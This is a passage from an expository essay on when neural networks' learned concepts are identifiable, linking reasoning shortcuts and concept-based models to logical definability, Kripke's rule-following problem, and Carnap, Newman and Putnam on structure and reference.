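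The guarantee in *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) requires at least as many linearly independent tasks as there are factors. A task that is a weighted sum of earlier ones doesn't count toward that number. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) proves a related result for yes-or-no tasks and noisy inputs: any network that gives the best possible answers must internally represent an optimal estimate of the true factors.

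More tasks of the same kind can't undo the mixing. If the network replaces its features f with L f and each task's weights W with WL⁻¹, every prediction stays the same, because WL⁻¹L f = W f. A new task comes with new weights, which the network can adjust in the same way. Separating the factors therefore requires a further assumption. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) looks for statistically independent features, and with as many tasks as factors it recovers the factors except for their order and scale.

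Lachapelle and colleagues assume instead that each task depends on only a few factors, and they require the network to use as few features per task as the true solution does. Suppose that one task asks for twice the size s and another for three times the brightness b. With the true factors, each task needs one feature. A network with the mixed features u = s + b and v = s − b can also answer both, since

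2s = u + v and 3b = 1.5u − 1.5v,

but now each task needs two features, so the network breaks the requirement.

For this to work in general, the tasks that ignore any given factor must together use all the other factors. With size, brightness and angle, tasks on each of the three pairs are enough. If every task that depends on size also depends on brightness and vice versa, the network can mix those two without extra features. The theorem also assumes infinitely many tasks with continuously varying weights, and Lachapelle and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong with a finite set of weights. They leave open what happens when the answers aren't weighted sums.

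Even all these assumptions together don't determine the order of the factors. The network can store brightness first and size second, and if it swaps the weights in every task to match, the predictions and the number of features each task uses stay the same. With m factors there are m! possible orders. Each feature can also be stretched, or reversed so that a high value for "brightness" means a dark object. A fixed rule would often prevent this, because it takes each concept from a particular position, as the ambulance's rule does with pedestrians and red lights.

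Lachapelle and colleagues tested their method on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images with known factors. The answer to each task was a random weighted sum of a few factors, plus noise. They measured how closely each learned feature followed one true factor. When the penalty on extra features was set to the right strength, their method matched or beat the alternatives in every setting. It still worked well when the true factors were strongly correlated, while the method that looks for independent features did much worse. But they found the right strength by comparing the features with the true factors. They couldn't have chosen it by testing predictions on new images, because a network with mixed features can predict just as well.

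## What survives every further check

On the counter wheel, "add one" and negation left one misreading, the shift by five. Adding doubling removed it, but adding tripling did not. An engineer could have predicted both results without counting maps, because "add one" and negation are enough to define tripling but not doubling.

A relation is *definable* from others (logicians say "first-order definable") if someone can write it down using only those relations, equality and the words "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for every". For example, "add three" is definable from "add one", because z is three more than y if there are digits u and v such that u follows y, v follows u and z follows v. Tripling is definable from "add one" and "is the negative of". Two digits, 0 and 5, are their own negatives. If p is either of them and y is k steps after p, then 3y is 3k steps after p, because 3p ends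 in the same digit as p (3 × 0 = 0 and 3 × 5 = 15). So z is the triple of y exactly when there is a digit p that is its own negative and, for some k from 0 to 9, y is k steps after p and z is 3k steps after p.

### Why derived checks never break a symmetry

A one-to-one relabelling σ is a symmetry of a relation R if R(a, b) holds exactly when R(σ(a), σ(b)) holds, and likewise for relations between more than two values. If σ is a symmetry of some relations, it is also a symmetry of everything definable from them. We can prove this by building up the definition piece by piece and checking that relabelling never changes whether a piece is true.

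The smallest pieces are the old relations, which σ preserves by assumption, and equality, which it preserves because it is one-to-one. σ also preserves compounds built with "and", "or" and "not", because whether a compound is true depends only on whether its parts are. For "there is", suppose some value c makes a piece true of a. Then σ(c) makes it true of σ(a). Conversely, suppose some value d makes it true of σ(a). Since σ reaches every value, d is σ(c) for some c, and this c makes the piece true of a. "For every" means the same as "there is no exception", so it needs no separate argument.

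Semenov and Soprunov (2013) point out in *A Combinatorial Version of the Svenonius Theorem on Definability* that adding a relation can never increase the number of symmetries. If the new relation is definable from the old ones, the number stays the same. The result also applies to single values. Turning the wheel by one notch preserves "add one" but moves every digit, so nobody can single out 0 just from which digit follows which.

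A derived check can still make up for gaps in the data. Suppose the photographs never show the wheel turning from 4 to 5 or from 9 to 0. Then "add one" links the readings only within two separate groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, so 10 × 10 = 100 maps survive. Testing "add three" on the turn from 3 to 6 links the groups and leaves ten maps. If the data had shown every turn, "add one" alone would have left the same ten, and no further test derived from it can rule out any of them.

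### The converse on a finite set

Conversely, if there are finitely many values, any relation that every symmetry preserves is definable. The proof constructs the definition, starting with a complete description of the old relations. For the wheel with "add one", the description is "x₀ to x₉ are ten different digits, there are no others, each follows the one before it, and x₀ follows x₉". Ten lists of digits fit this description, one for each rotation. In general, the lists that fit are exactly those that a symmetry produces from the original list.

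Suppose every symmetry preserves a new relation N. Then N can be defined as "there is a list that fits the description, and the digits in question are at one of the following places in it", followed by the places where N holds in the original list. Any list that fits the description gives the same result, because a symmetry connects it with the original and preserves N. *On Logically Cyclic Groups* (2014) notes that it relies on an elementary argument of this kind for finite groups.

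On a finite set of values, a new relation breaks at least one symmetry of the old relations exactly when it cannot be defined from them. Doubling breaks the shift by five, so no formula using only "add one" and negation can define doubling. This criterion covers only symmetries, and checks tied to particular inputs can leave other alternatives, as happened when the engineer forbade reading a 0 as a 2.

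In 1900 the logician Alessandro Padoa described a way to prove that a set of axioms doesn't define one of its terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains that the proof needs only two interpretations that satisfy the axioms and agree on everything except that term. A reasoning shortcut provides a similar pair, because the network's concepts and the intended ones satisfy the same checks but stand for different things.

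The encyclopedia applies the method to truth in arithmetic. Every sentence of arithmetic gets a code number, and a new word "true" must apply to a sentence's number exactly when the sentence holds. If some numbers aren't the code of any sentence, two interpretations can meet all the requirements and still disagree about whether "true" applies to those numbers. So the requirements don't define the word, even though there are infinitely many of them.

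Evert Beth proved the converse of Padoa's method in 1953. If first-order axioms never allow more than one interpretation of a term once the other terms are interpreted, they imply an explicit definition of it in those other terms. The theorem doesn't hold for second-order logic, in which formulas can also refer to all sets of things.

### The integers, one relation at a time

The whole numbers, positive and negative, show how much a single relation can change. Here are the symmetries that remain after different checks:

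| Relations checked | Symmetries that remain |
|---|---|
| Equality only | Every one-to-one relabelling |
| y = x + 2 | Shift the even and odd numbers separately, and exchange the two groups or not |
| x and y are neighbours | Every shift x → x + c and every reflection x → c − x |
| y = x + 1 | Every shift |
| x + y = z | x → x and x → −x |
| x × y = z | Exchange prime factors and change their signs |
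| x + y = z and y = x + 1 | x → x |
| x + y = z and x × y = z | x → x |

A symmetry h of the integers under addition must satisfy h(x + y) = h(x) + h(y), so h(n) = n × h(1). Every integer must be a value of h, so h(1) is 1 or −1. Multiplication then rules out −1, because 1 × 1 = 1 would become (−1) × (−1) = −1, which is false.

Multiplication alone leaves infinitely many symmetries. For example, a network could swap the factors 2 and 3 in every number, which turns 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 into 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. The product 4 × 3 = 12 becomes 9 × 2 = 18, which is still correct.

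"Add one" leaves infinitely many symmetries and addition leaves only two, but a map can preserve addition without preserving "add one", so the table isn't a simple ranking from weak to strong. For example, x → −x preserves every sum but turns the step up from 3 to 4 into a step down from −3 to −4. Neither relation can be defined from the other, and together they leave only the intended map.

Checking "less than" also rules out x → −x, so it helps when the engineer has checked only sums, but it adds nothing once the engineer checks both sums and products. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved that an integer is at least 0 exactly when it is the sum of four squares, so addition and multiplication already define the order.

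### Where the converse fails

The finite criterion doesn't carry over to all infinite sets. It holds if, for each k, the lists of k values fall into finitely many kinds under the symmetries. *A Complexity Dichotomy for Temporal Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2024) uses this result. The fractions ordered by size meet the condition, but the integers with "add one" don't. Their symmetries are shifts, which never change the difference between two numbers, so there are infinitely many kinds of pair.

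Suppose the engineer checks only which integers are neighbours. *The Lattice of Definability for Integers with Successor* (Semenov and Soprunov, 2012) studies a relation that every shift and reflection preserves but that isn't definable from "neighbour". It holds for two steps, from x to y and from u to v, if both have length one and go in the same direction. Reflections preserve it because they reverse both steps. It isn't definable because, roughly, a formula of fixed length can reach only so far along a chain of neighbours, so it can't express whether two steps that are very far apart go in the same direction.

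To prove this, Semenov and Soprunov use a larger structure made of many separate copies of the integers side by side. The same first-order sentences about neighbours are true in this structure and in the ordinary integers. A relabelling can reverse one copy and leave the others alone, which preserves all the neighbours but breaks the new relation between steps in that copy and steps in the others. Lars Svenonius proved in 1959 that if a relation isn't definable from the old ones, some relabelling breaks it while preserving the old relations, either in the original structure or in another that satisfies the same sentences.

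An engineer working with an unlimited set of values can therefore rely on only half of the criterion. A definable relation never breaks a symmetry, but a relation that isn't definable might not break one either.

### The two square roots of −1

The integers can't be relabelled without disrupting addition or multiplication, but the complex numbers can, even if every real number stays fixed. The relabelling that does this is called *complex conjugation*, and it replaces a + bi with a − bi. Suppose a network represents arrows on a map as complex numbers, with 1 for an arrow one kilometre east and i for one kilometre north. If the network swaps north and south, it applies complex conjugation to every arrow.

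Sums survive this, because the north-south parts add up with their signs reversed. So do products. The rule is

(a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i.

Reversing the signs of b and d leaves ac − bd unchanged and reverses the sign of ad + bc, so multiplying two conjugates gives the conjugate of the product. Any equation with real coefficients therefore holds for a + bi exactly when it holds for a − bi. For example, z² − 2z + 5 = 0 has the solutions 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i. The confused network would still pass if the engineer tested every such equation and labeled every arrow that points due east or west, but it would fail if the engineer labeled even one arrow that points north.

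In pure mathematics, the ambiguity does no harm. Shapiro, in *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism*, argues that anything true of one square root of −1 is true of the other, and suggests that "i" works like a parameter, a letter that stands for one of them without specifying which. The ambiguity does matter in navigation, because a ship's navigator has to know which direction is north and which is south.

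### Collapses and inequality

A collapse, which maps different concepts to the same value, can pass every check even if no symmetry does. For example, if a network represents every integer as 0, its representations still satisfy every sum and product, since 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 × 0 = 0. The last row of the table doesn't include this map because it isn't one-to-one.

Such a map passes because many checks work in only one direction. They require a relation that holds for the true values to hold for the readings, but they also allow a relation that is false for the true values to hold for the readings. For example, the sum 1 + 1 = 3 is false, but the network turns it into 0 + 0 = 0, which is true. The earlier proof therefore fails at the word "not". It also fails at "for every", because a collapse on a finite set leaves some values unused, and the exceptions may be among them.

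Definitions that use only "and", "or" and "there is" still work. If some value c makes part of a definition true, the network's reading of c makes that part true of the network's readings of the other values. *Decidability of Definability* (Bodirsky, Pinsker and Tsankov, 2010) states that, for a large class of infinite structures, a relation is definable with only these and equality exactly when every map that preserves the old relations in this one-way sense also preserves the new one. The finite case follows from the earlier recipe if the description leaves out everything that begins with "not".

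This makes inequality an unusual relation, because adding it removes every collapse without breaking any symmetry. Different values must now have different readings, but "x is different from y" is just "not x = y", so it was always definable. On a finite set, only the symmetries then remain. As *The complexity of positive first-order logic without equality* (2010) notes, a one-way map on a finite structure that reaches every value is always a symmetry. Such a map is one-to-one, so if a relation holds in 20 cases, the map moves them to 20 different cases where it holds. The relation holds in no other cases, so no false case can become true.

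On the integers, this argument fails because a one-to-one map can leave values unused. Reading every number as its double preserves all sums and inequalities, although it is neither a symmetry nor a collapse. The engineer would need another relation, such as "add one" or multiplication, to rule out this reading.

Checking in both directions catches many collapses without a separate inequality, but not all of them. The relation "this scene requires the car to stop" holds for both a pedestrian and a red light, so reading every pedestrian as a red light never changes whether the relation holds. Button (2006), in *Realistic structuralism's identity crisis*, discusses the same difficulty for mathematical objects. The numbers i and −i have the same properties, but i is the conjugate of −i and not of itself, so this relation shows that there are two of them. In a diagram of two points with no lines,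 each point has the same relations to itself as to the other, so the diagram's relations don't show that there are two points, and the inequality has to come from elsewhere.

### What logic can say about truth

Suppose a model judges n basic, or *atomic*, statements true or false, such as "the bridge is open" and "the ferry is running". The statements are independent if every combination of truth values is logically possible. An engineer can't check them directly but can ask the model about any compound built from them with "and", "or" and "not", which have their usual meanings.

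Any assignment of truth values to the atomic statements passes every logical check if the values of the compound statements are worked out from it. A statement and its negation always get opposite values, a conjunction is true exactly when both its parts are, and no valid argument leads from true premises to a false conclusion. With n atomic statements, exactly 2ⁿ assignments pass, because each atomic statement can be true or false and together they determine the value of every compound.

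With 20 atomic statements, 1,048,576 assignments survive, even if the engineer adds all of the infinitely many compound sentences. This is because replacing an atomic statement with its negation wherever it occurs preserves every logical connection between the sentences. For example, "the bridge is open and the ferry is running" becomes "the bridge is closed and the ferry is running". Choosing which statements to negate can turn any of the 2ⁿ assignments into any other, including the one that gets every atomic statement wrong.

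Statements that aren't independent allow fewer combinations of true and false. A team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so three of the four combinations for those two statements remain. But that rule comes from knowledge of football rather than logic, and the remaining combinations still include one where the team wins the cup and one where it goes out in the group stage. A model that gives probabilities has even more freedom, since any weighted average of consistent true-or-false assignments also passes the checks.

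Swapping "true" and "false" everywhere, in compounds as well as atomic statements, is a different kind of error. Negation can't detect it, because a statement and its negation still have opposite values after the swap. Conjunction can:

| A, B and "A and B" | After the swap | Does "and" still work? |
|---|---|---|
| true, true, true | false, false, false | Yes |
| true, false, false | false, true, true | No |
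| false, true, false | true, false, true | No |
| false, false, false | true, true, true | Yes |

The swapped model passes the test unless at least one conjunction combines a true statement with a false one.

The definability criterion shows which other checks would help. With only two truth values, the only symmetries of negation are swapping them and leaving them unchanged. A relation between truth values is therefore definable from negation exactly when the swap preserves it. If three statements all switch truth value, so does "At least two of these three statements are true", so checking this majority rule adds nothing. The swap doesn't preserve conjunction, so checking conjunction does add something, provided that the model can't also reinterpret "and" as "or".

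Conjunction determines which of the two values acts as "true" in compounds, but not which atomic statements have that value. A model can reverse its judgement of every atomic statement, apply "and" correctly to the results, and pass. Each label on an atomic statement fixes only that statement's value, so if the engineer labels k of the n statements, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ assignments remain. With 20 statements and 15 labels, 32 assignments remain, and the labels on the statement about the bridge and 14 others provide no logical information about the ferry. These are the assignments logic allows, and only experiments can show which one a trained language model follows.

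### Finitely many tests on an unlimited domain

Some wrong functions survive only because testing has to stop somewhere. The best-known example comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein and is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant *quus*, which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's past answers fit both functions, which differ only on sums the person has never done, such as 68 + 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5.

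Unlike the network that confuses north with south, a program that computes quus fails when asked for 68 + 57. It also violates ordinary laws of arithmetic such as associativity, since (50 quus 50) quus 1 = 100 quus 1 = 5, but 50 quus (50 quus 1) = 50 quus 51 = 101. Any given version of quus is easy to catch, but for any finite list of tests, the sceptic can move the threshold from 57 to a number larger than any in the list, and the new version will pass them all.

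Kripke's sceptic makes a stronger claim than an engineer needs to worry about. The sceptic grants the speaker perfect knowledge of their own mind and past behaviour, and argues that even then no fact makes it true that they meant plus. Pointing to a general rule, such as "count out both heaps together", doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Kripke presented the argument without endorsing it. He also considered the reply that plus is the simpler hypothesis, and argued that this reply fails too.

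Another reply appeals to what the speaker would answer if asked. People can't add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so their actual dispositions don't cover those sums. The philosopher Simon Blackburn compares the speaker to a glass, which is disposed to break on a distant star although nobody could get it there intact. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could have the same physical nature there, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. We learn little about the actual speaker from what a speaker with that brain would answer. A pocket calculator raises a similar problem, because what it would do with more memory depends on how someone extended it.

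The engineer's problem is much easier if the unknown function belongs to a restricted class. Suppose it is a polynomial of degree at most d, which is a sum of multiples of 1, x, x² and so on up to xᵈ. Then its values at d + 1 different inputs determine it. If two such polynomials agreed at all d + 1 inputs, their difference would be a polynomial of degree at most d with d + 1 zeros, which is possible only if the difference is 0 everywhere.

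For example, if f(0) = 1, f(1) = 3 and the graph of f is a straight line, then f(x) = 2x + 1. If f may also contain a multiple of x², the same two tests leave

f(x) = 2x + 1 + c × x(x − 1)

for every number c, and f(2) could be anything. In general, after tests at x₁ to xₖ, the engineer can add any multiple of (x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₖ) without changing a single tested value. Without a limit on the degree, no finite number of tests is enough.

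The same approach rules out quus. If the program must compute ax + by + c for some fixed a, b and c, then the three sums 0 + 0 = 0, 1 + 0 = 1 and 0 + 1 = 1 force it to be addition for all numbers. These sums are enough because quus doesn't have that form.

But the engineer then needs a reason to believe that the program's function belongs to the class. Passing those three tests doesn't provide one, because quus passes them too. The best reason is usually how the program works. If a network can only multiply its inputs by fixed weights and add the results, its design guarantees that its function is in the class. A preference for simple functions is a weaker reason. Even if it doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, it may be a sensible guide to what a program computes, depending on what training tends to produce.

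Tests can sometimes support the restriction as well. If a program on 100-bit inputs passes the linearity test, the engineer can identify the linear function it is close to from 100 known answers, one for each input with a single 1, using the voting method to correct scattered errors. This works because the test draws at random from all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. Nobody can draw from all the whole numbers with equal probability, and any other way of drawing them makes sufficiently large numbers as rare as the sceptic needs.

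Real machines have limited inputs, so exhaustive testing is sometimes possible. An adder for two eight-bit numbers has only 65,536 pairs of inputs, and a computer can quickly try them all. An adder for 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, far too many to try. Even a complete test shows only how the machine behaved during the test. Philosophers call an object *grue* if it is green before some date and blue afterwards, and an adder with a hidden clock could likewise add correctly until next January and then answer 5. To rule that out today, the engineer has to look at the circuit.

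## When the relations have no fixed meaning of their own

The sum 0 + 1 = 1 removed every remaining shortcut from MNIST-EvenOdd because a program did the adding. If the network read 0 as 5 and 1 as 6, the program returned 11, and training could not change the program. But if the network also has to learn how to add, it can keep its wrong readings and learn that 5 "plus" 6 is 1.

All the results so far that added relations let the concepts change their meaning while "plus", "not" and "stop if" kept theirs. If the rule can change too, take any network that gives the right answers with a concept map α and a rule β. Relabel its concepts with any one-to-one map σ, and let the new rule undo σ before it applies β. The answers stay the same, because

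β(σ⁻¹(σ(α(g)))) = β(α(g)).

No check on the answers alone can tell these two networks apart, however many questions the engineer asks.

### Learning the concepts and the rule together

*Concept-based models* pick out concepts and then predict the answer from them with a simple rule, often a weighted sum. They learn the concepts and the rule from the same data. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model by the pair (α, β).

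Some relabellings are acceptable, because nobody has named the concepts in advance and someone has to work out afterwards which output stands for what. A pair of learned concepts and a learned rule has the *intended semantics* if each learned concept is a one-to-one relabelling of a single true concept, in any order, and the learned rule undoes the relabelling and reordering before it applies the true rule. A *joint reasoning shortcut* is any other pair that gets the best possible score on the training data.

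With a fixed rule, the car that stops for pedestrians and red lights has 27 surviving maps. To count the pairs when it learns the rule as well, start with the empty road, which the network can report as any of the four output combinations. The other three scenes have to avoid that combination, because they need a different answer. They can use all three of the remaining combinations (6 ways), two of them (18 ways) or one (3 ways). The rule can give either answer for each combination that the network never outputs, so the number of pairs is

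4 × (6 × 1 + 18 × 2 + 3 × 4) = 216.

Eight of these have the intended semantics, because the two concepts can come in either order and each can be reversed. The other 208 are joint shortcuts. Swapping pedestrians with red lights now counts as intended, since neither output started with a name.

Extra tasks help less than they did with fixed rules, when the car, the ambulance and the buzzer that sounds for a pedestrian at a red light together left only the intended map. If the network learns all three rules, all 4! = 24 one-to-one maps survive, and 16 of them are joint shortcuts. In one of these, the first output is on when exactly one of the two hazards is present, and the second correctly reports pedestrians. The car can still stop when either output is on, and the ambulance when the second is on. Only the buzzer needs a new rule: it sounds when the second output is on and the first is off.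 A fourth task would rule out none of the 24 maps, because the network would learn its rule too.

Restricting what each network sees works better. If one network sees only the traffic light and another only the road, each must report its concept either correctly or in reverse, for the same reason as with a fixed rule. That leaves four pairs, all with the intended semantics.

### Sums and parities with a learned rule

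Digit tasks differ greatly in how much they depend on a fixed rule. Suppose one network reads two pictures separately, each showing a digit from 0 to 3, and every pair of digits occurs in the data.

| Task | Maps left with the rule fixed | Pairs left with the rule learned | Pairs with the intended semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the digits | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Whether the sum is odd or even | 32 | 55,320 | 24 |

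For sums, if the network read two different digits a and b alike, the rule would get the same input for (a, a) and (a, b), although their sums differ. So the readings must be one-to-one, which allows 4! = 24 maps. Under each map, all 16 pairs of readings occur, so the data determine the whole rule, and there are no joint shortcuts.

For parity, the network may read 0 and 2 alike, and also 1 and 3, but it can't merge an even digit with an odd one. If it merges nothing, there are again 24 map-rule pairs. If it merges one of the two groups, there are 2 × 24 = 48 possible maps, each using nine of the 16 pairs of readings. The rule can give either output for the other seven, so there are 48 × 2⁷ = 6,144 map-rule pairs. If it merges both groups, there are 12 maps, each leaving 12 pairs of readings unused, which gives 12 × 2¹² = 49,152. The total is 55,320.

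Most of these pairs differ only in how the rule would treat readings that the network never produces. The pairs contain only 84 different concept maps, compared with 32 when the rule is fixed.

Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts with the fixed parity rule and about 100,000 with a learned one, for the digits 0 to 4. Their figures fit the digits 0 to 3 if the network may also report the two digits in either order, which doubles the counts to 64 and 110,640. For the digits 0 to 4 in a fixed order, the same method gives 180 maps and 57,917,560 pairs.

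Their main theorem is that if a task has no definite joint shortcuts, every model with the best possible score has the intended semantics. It is therefore enough to count definite pairs and ignore networks that mix several pairs. The theorem needs the same conditions as the result for fixed rules. One of them, that a model can't become more confident by hedging between concept values, fails for some concept-based models but holds for most of those in their experiments.

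The experiments used all ten digits, and the results largely matched the counts. On sums, a model that learned its own rule scored 99 out of 100 for its concepts and 100 for its rule. On parity, a model called Deep Symbolic Learning scored 94 for its answers and 7 for its concepts, and a variant that used probabilistic logic scored 99 and 7. A network would score about 7 for its concepts if it read all the even digits as one value and all the odd digits as another. Matching each value with its best digit would give two digits an F1 score of 33 and the other eight 0, for an average of 6.7.

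DeepProbLog, which had the correct parity rule from the start, scored 43 for its concepts. It did better than the two models above, but a correct rule still leaves many shortcuts in this task.

A learned rule is most dangerous when the data have gaps. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a model on parity without pairs that had an even digit first and an odd digit second. It scored 99 on the kinds of pair it had seen and 1 on the missing kind, far worse than guessing. They had described a shortcut that would do this, in which the network reads even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and the rule subtracts the second reading from the first. This gives the right label for the three kinds of pair in the data, but −1 for the missing kind.

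Labelling the concepts raised the score on the missing pairs to only 40, because the labels didn't determine what answers the rule should give for those pairs. Training the rule directly on correct concepts and answers left the score at 1, because the network's readings could still be wrong. Doing both raised it to 97. Marconato and colleagues likewise conclude that concept labels and multi-task learning reduce joint shortcuts but don't remove them all.

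### Carnap's railway map

Philosophers met the same problem in the 1920s, when they asked whether science could describe the world by its structure alone. Rudolf Carnap thought it could. In his 1928 book *Der logische Aufbau der Welt*, he imagines a railway map that shows stations as dots joined by lines, without names or true distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* quotes his method for identifying the stations. You first look for the junctions where the most lines meet. Then you count the stations along each line to the next junction, and if two junctions still look alike, you compare their neighbours.

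This can work with only seven stations. Suppose one is a junction, and the three branches leaving it have one, two and three stations. The junction is the only place where three lines meet, the branches have different lengths, and each station has its own place along its branch, so every station has a unique description. If the longest branch loses its last station, two branches have the same length and you can't tell them apart on the map.

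Carnap's remedy is to add relations. A road from the end of one of those two branches to the station on the shortest branch would distinguish them. If roads weren't enough, he would add telephone lines, then climate and trade, and eventually every relation known to science. Two places that still matched would be indistinguishable for science as a whole.

This is the engineer's strategy of adding relations until no symmetry is left. But it works only if we know which lines are railways and which are roads. Carnap also wanted to describe the relations by their diagrams, without naming them. He assumed that someone could inspect the country and see which diagram showed the railways.

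### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell held a similar view in 1927, that we know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing about the qualities of the things in it. The mathematician Max Newman attacked this view in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He took it to mean that some relation R gives the world a certain structure W, and that we know nothing else about R. In Russell's own logic, any list of pairs counts as a relation. So if a collection has the right number of members, we can match them with the dots in a diagram of W and say that R holds wherever the diagram has a line. We then learn nothing from the claim about structure except how many things there are.

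Seven teaspoons, for example, have the structure of the seven-station railway. We can match the spoons with the dots in 7! = 5,040 ways, and each gives a different list of "connected" spoons.

Newman argued that accepting only real relations and rejecting arbitrary lists would not rescue Russell's view, because trivial relations easily meet that requirement. For example, a relation might link the first of four objects to each of the others and hold between no other pair. If we call the first object *a* and the others α, β and γ, the relation becomes "denoted by letters of different alphabets", which is trivial but real. A defender of Russell would have to require an *important* relation, and Newman thought it absurd to make importance a basic feature of the universe. He concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as which events are next to each other in space and time.

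Russell conceded Newman's point. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that Russell could already have answered it, because he held that we perceive some relations.

Carnap had noticed the difficulty himself. Near the end of his book, he tried to define even his one basic relation, a remembered similarity between experiences, by its structure. Shuffling the experiences produced rival relations with the same structure, so he added the requirement that the relation be "founded", meaning that people can experience it as natural. He hoped to count "founded" as a term of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this fails because logical terms keep their meaning under every one-to-one relabelling, while the purpose of "founded" is to separate a relation from its relabelled copies.

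*Structure, Knowledge, and Ostension* attributes Carnap's problem to his refusal to let science rely on pointing at things. For a network, a concept label serves the same purpose as pointing.

### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam extended the problem from relations to language as a whole. His argument relies on changing what names and predicates refer to at the same time. Suppose that "Rome" now refers to Paris, "Paris" to Oslo and "Oslo" to Rome, and that "is in Italy" now applies only to Paris. Suppose "is north of" shifts in the same way, so that it holds between two cities exactly when it used to hold between the cities they replaced. "Rome is in Italy" is still true, because "Rome" now refers to Paris and "is in Italy" applies to Paris. "Oslo is north of Rome" is also still true.

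The same works for any permutation σ of the things in the world. If a name referred to a, it now refers to σ(a), and if a predicate applied to the members of a set P, it now applies to the members of σ(P). Since a is in P exactly when σ(a) is in σ(P), every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Longer sentences keep theirs too, by the same argument that showed derived checks never break a symmetry. That argument required σ to preserve the relations, but any permutation works here because σ is applied to the relations as well as the things.

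Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, uses this freedom to argue that a theory that is ideal by our standards cannot be false. The argument has three premises:

1. The ideal theory is consistent, and the world contains enough things for it to describe.
2. If there are enough things, some way of matching words with things makes a consistent theory true.
3. Nothing makes one matching the correct one except that it makes our theory and our observations come out true.

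The matching in the second premise is therefore as correct as any other, so the theory is true. Observation doesn't rule out this matching, because an ideal theory already contains the right observation sentences, such as "there is a cow in front of me", and the matching makes those true as well.

The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, accepts a modest version of it. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, because the word "murder" already has a meaning. This is like training concepts under a fixed rule. The problem arises when all our words are supposed to get their meanings this way at once, which is like training the rule along with the concepts. Lewis also points out that the argument never uses the assumption that the theory is ideal, so if it worked, every consistent theory would be true,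 as long as the world was big enough.

### "Just more theory"

One reply to Putnam is that causes settle what words refer to. Our word "cow" refers to cows because cows, and not bicycles, lead us to use it. Putnam answers that "causes" is another word, and its reference is as hard to fix as that of "cow". If we add "words refer to what causes their use" to our theory, we can use a permutation to reinterpret "causes" and "refer" along with everything else, and the new sentence will still be true. On this view, any constraint we propose is just more theory, which can be reinterpreted in the same way.

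Lewis replies that this confuses a constraint, C, with C-theory, the sentences that describe it. He agrees with Putnam that adding C-theory to our beliefs does very little. But the proposal was that the correct matching must conform to C itself. If C holds, it excludes the deviant matchings whether or not anyone has described it.

The sceptic can keep asking what the words in the description of C refer to, and nobody can answer without using more words. Lewis grants that the sceptic wins the debate under those rules, but losing a debate doesn't make a person wrong. He thinks Putnam's reply is tempting because we assume that we alone decide what our words mean, and if we did, any constraint would have to be something we say or think.

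This answers the "just more theory" reply, but it doesn't show which constraint holds. Lewis infers that there must be one because Putnam's conclusion is so plainly false. He proposes a non-causal constraint, taken from G. H. Merrill, that words tend to refer to things and classes with boundaries in nature. In his view, silver things form a more natural class than green things, and green things a more natural one than grue things. The correct matching of words to referents is the one that best balances natural referents with true beliefs.

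Naturalness counts against a concept such as "red light or pedestrian", but not much against swapping "red light" and "pedestrian", since both are ordinary categories. A causal constraint can detect the swap, because pedestrians switch on the output called "red light". But the chain of causes runs from the lamp through the lens and the camera's sensor to the network, and causation alone doesn't settle which link the output is about. Lewis thought causal theories of reference often work but sometimes give the wrong result, and preferred to include causes among the descriptions that give a word its meaning.

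### Checks from outside the model

Lewis's distinction is easier to apply to a trained model than to human language, because engineers can either impose a constraint that training can't change or only describe the constraint to the model, which then has to interpret the description.

| Check | Fixed from outside | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A program adds the readings and compares the result with the right sum | "Plus" and the right sum | What each reading stands for |
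| A learned rule predicts the sum | The right sum | The readings and "plus" |
| A tester mirrors a photograph and a program compares the outputs | The change and "equal" | What the outputs stand for |
| A person labels a photograph "pedestrian" | The concept value for that photograph | Photographs without labels |
| A model judges whether its own statements agree | Which statements it has to compare | What they mean, and "agree" |
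| A prompt defines "red light" | The wording | What the words in the definition mean |

Suppose a language model ignores the word "no" in "there is no pedestrian", and gives both this statement and "there is a pedestrian" a probability of 0.9. A program that checks whether the two probabilities sum to 1 gets 1.8 and reports an error. If an engineer instead asks the model whether its two answers agree, it may well answer yes, because it reads both statements the same way. Using a second model as the judge helps only if that model doesn't misread the statements too.

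An outside check can still be too weak, as the car's stopping rule was. Fixing a relation's meaning only prevents the model from satisfying the relation by changing that meaning.

Measurement can enforce a causal constraint in the same way. To test whether a model's red-light output responds only to red lights, an engineer could find a junction where someone is crossing in front of a red light, and switch off the lamp. If the output stays on, it is responding to something else. If the engineer only added the sentence "the red-light output responds only to red lights" to the model's instructions, the model might repeat it while still confusing pedestrians with red lights.

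## How many concept labels finish the job

Ten readings of the counter wheel satisfy "add one", because the relation still holds when every digit's value shifts by the same amount. Relations derived from "add one" also hold under these shifts, so they rule out none of the ten. One picture labelled 0 rules out nine, because the only symmetries left are those that keep the labelled value in place.

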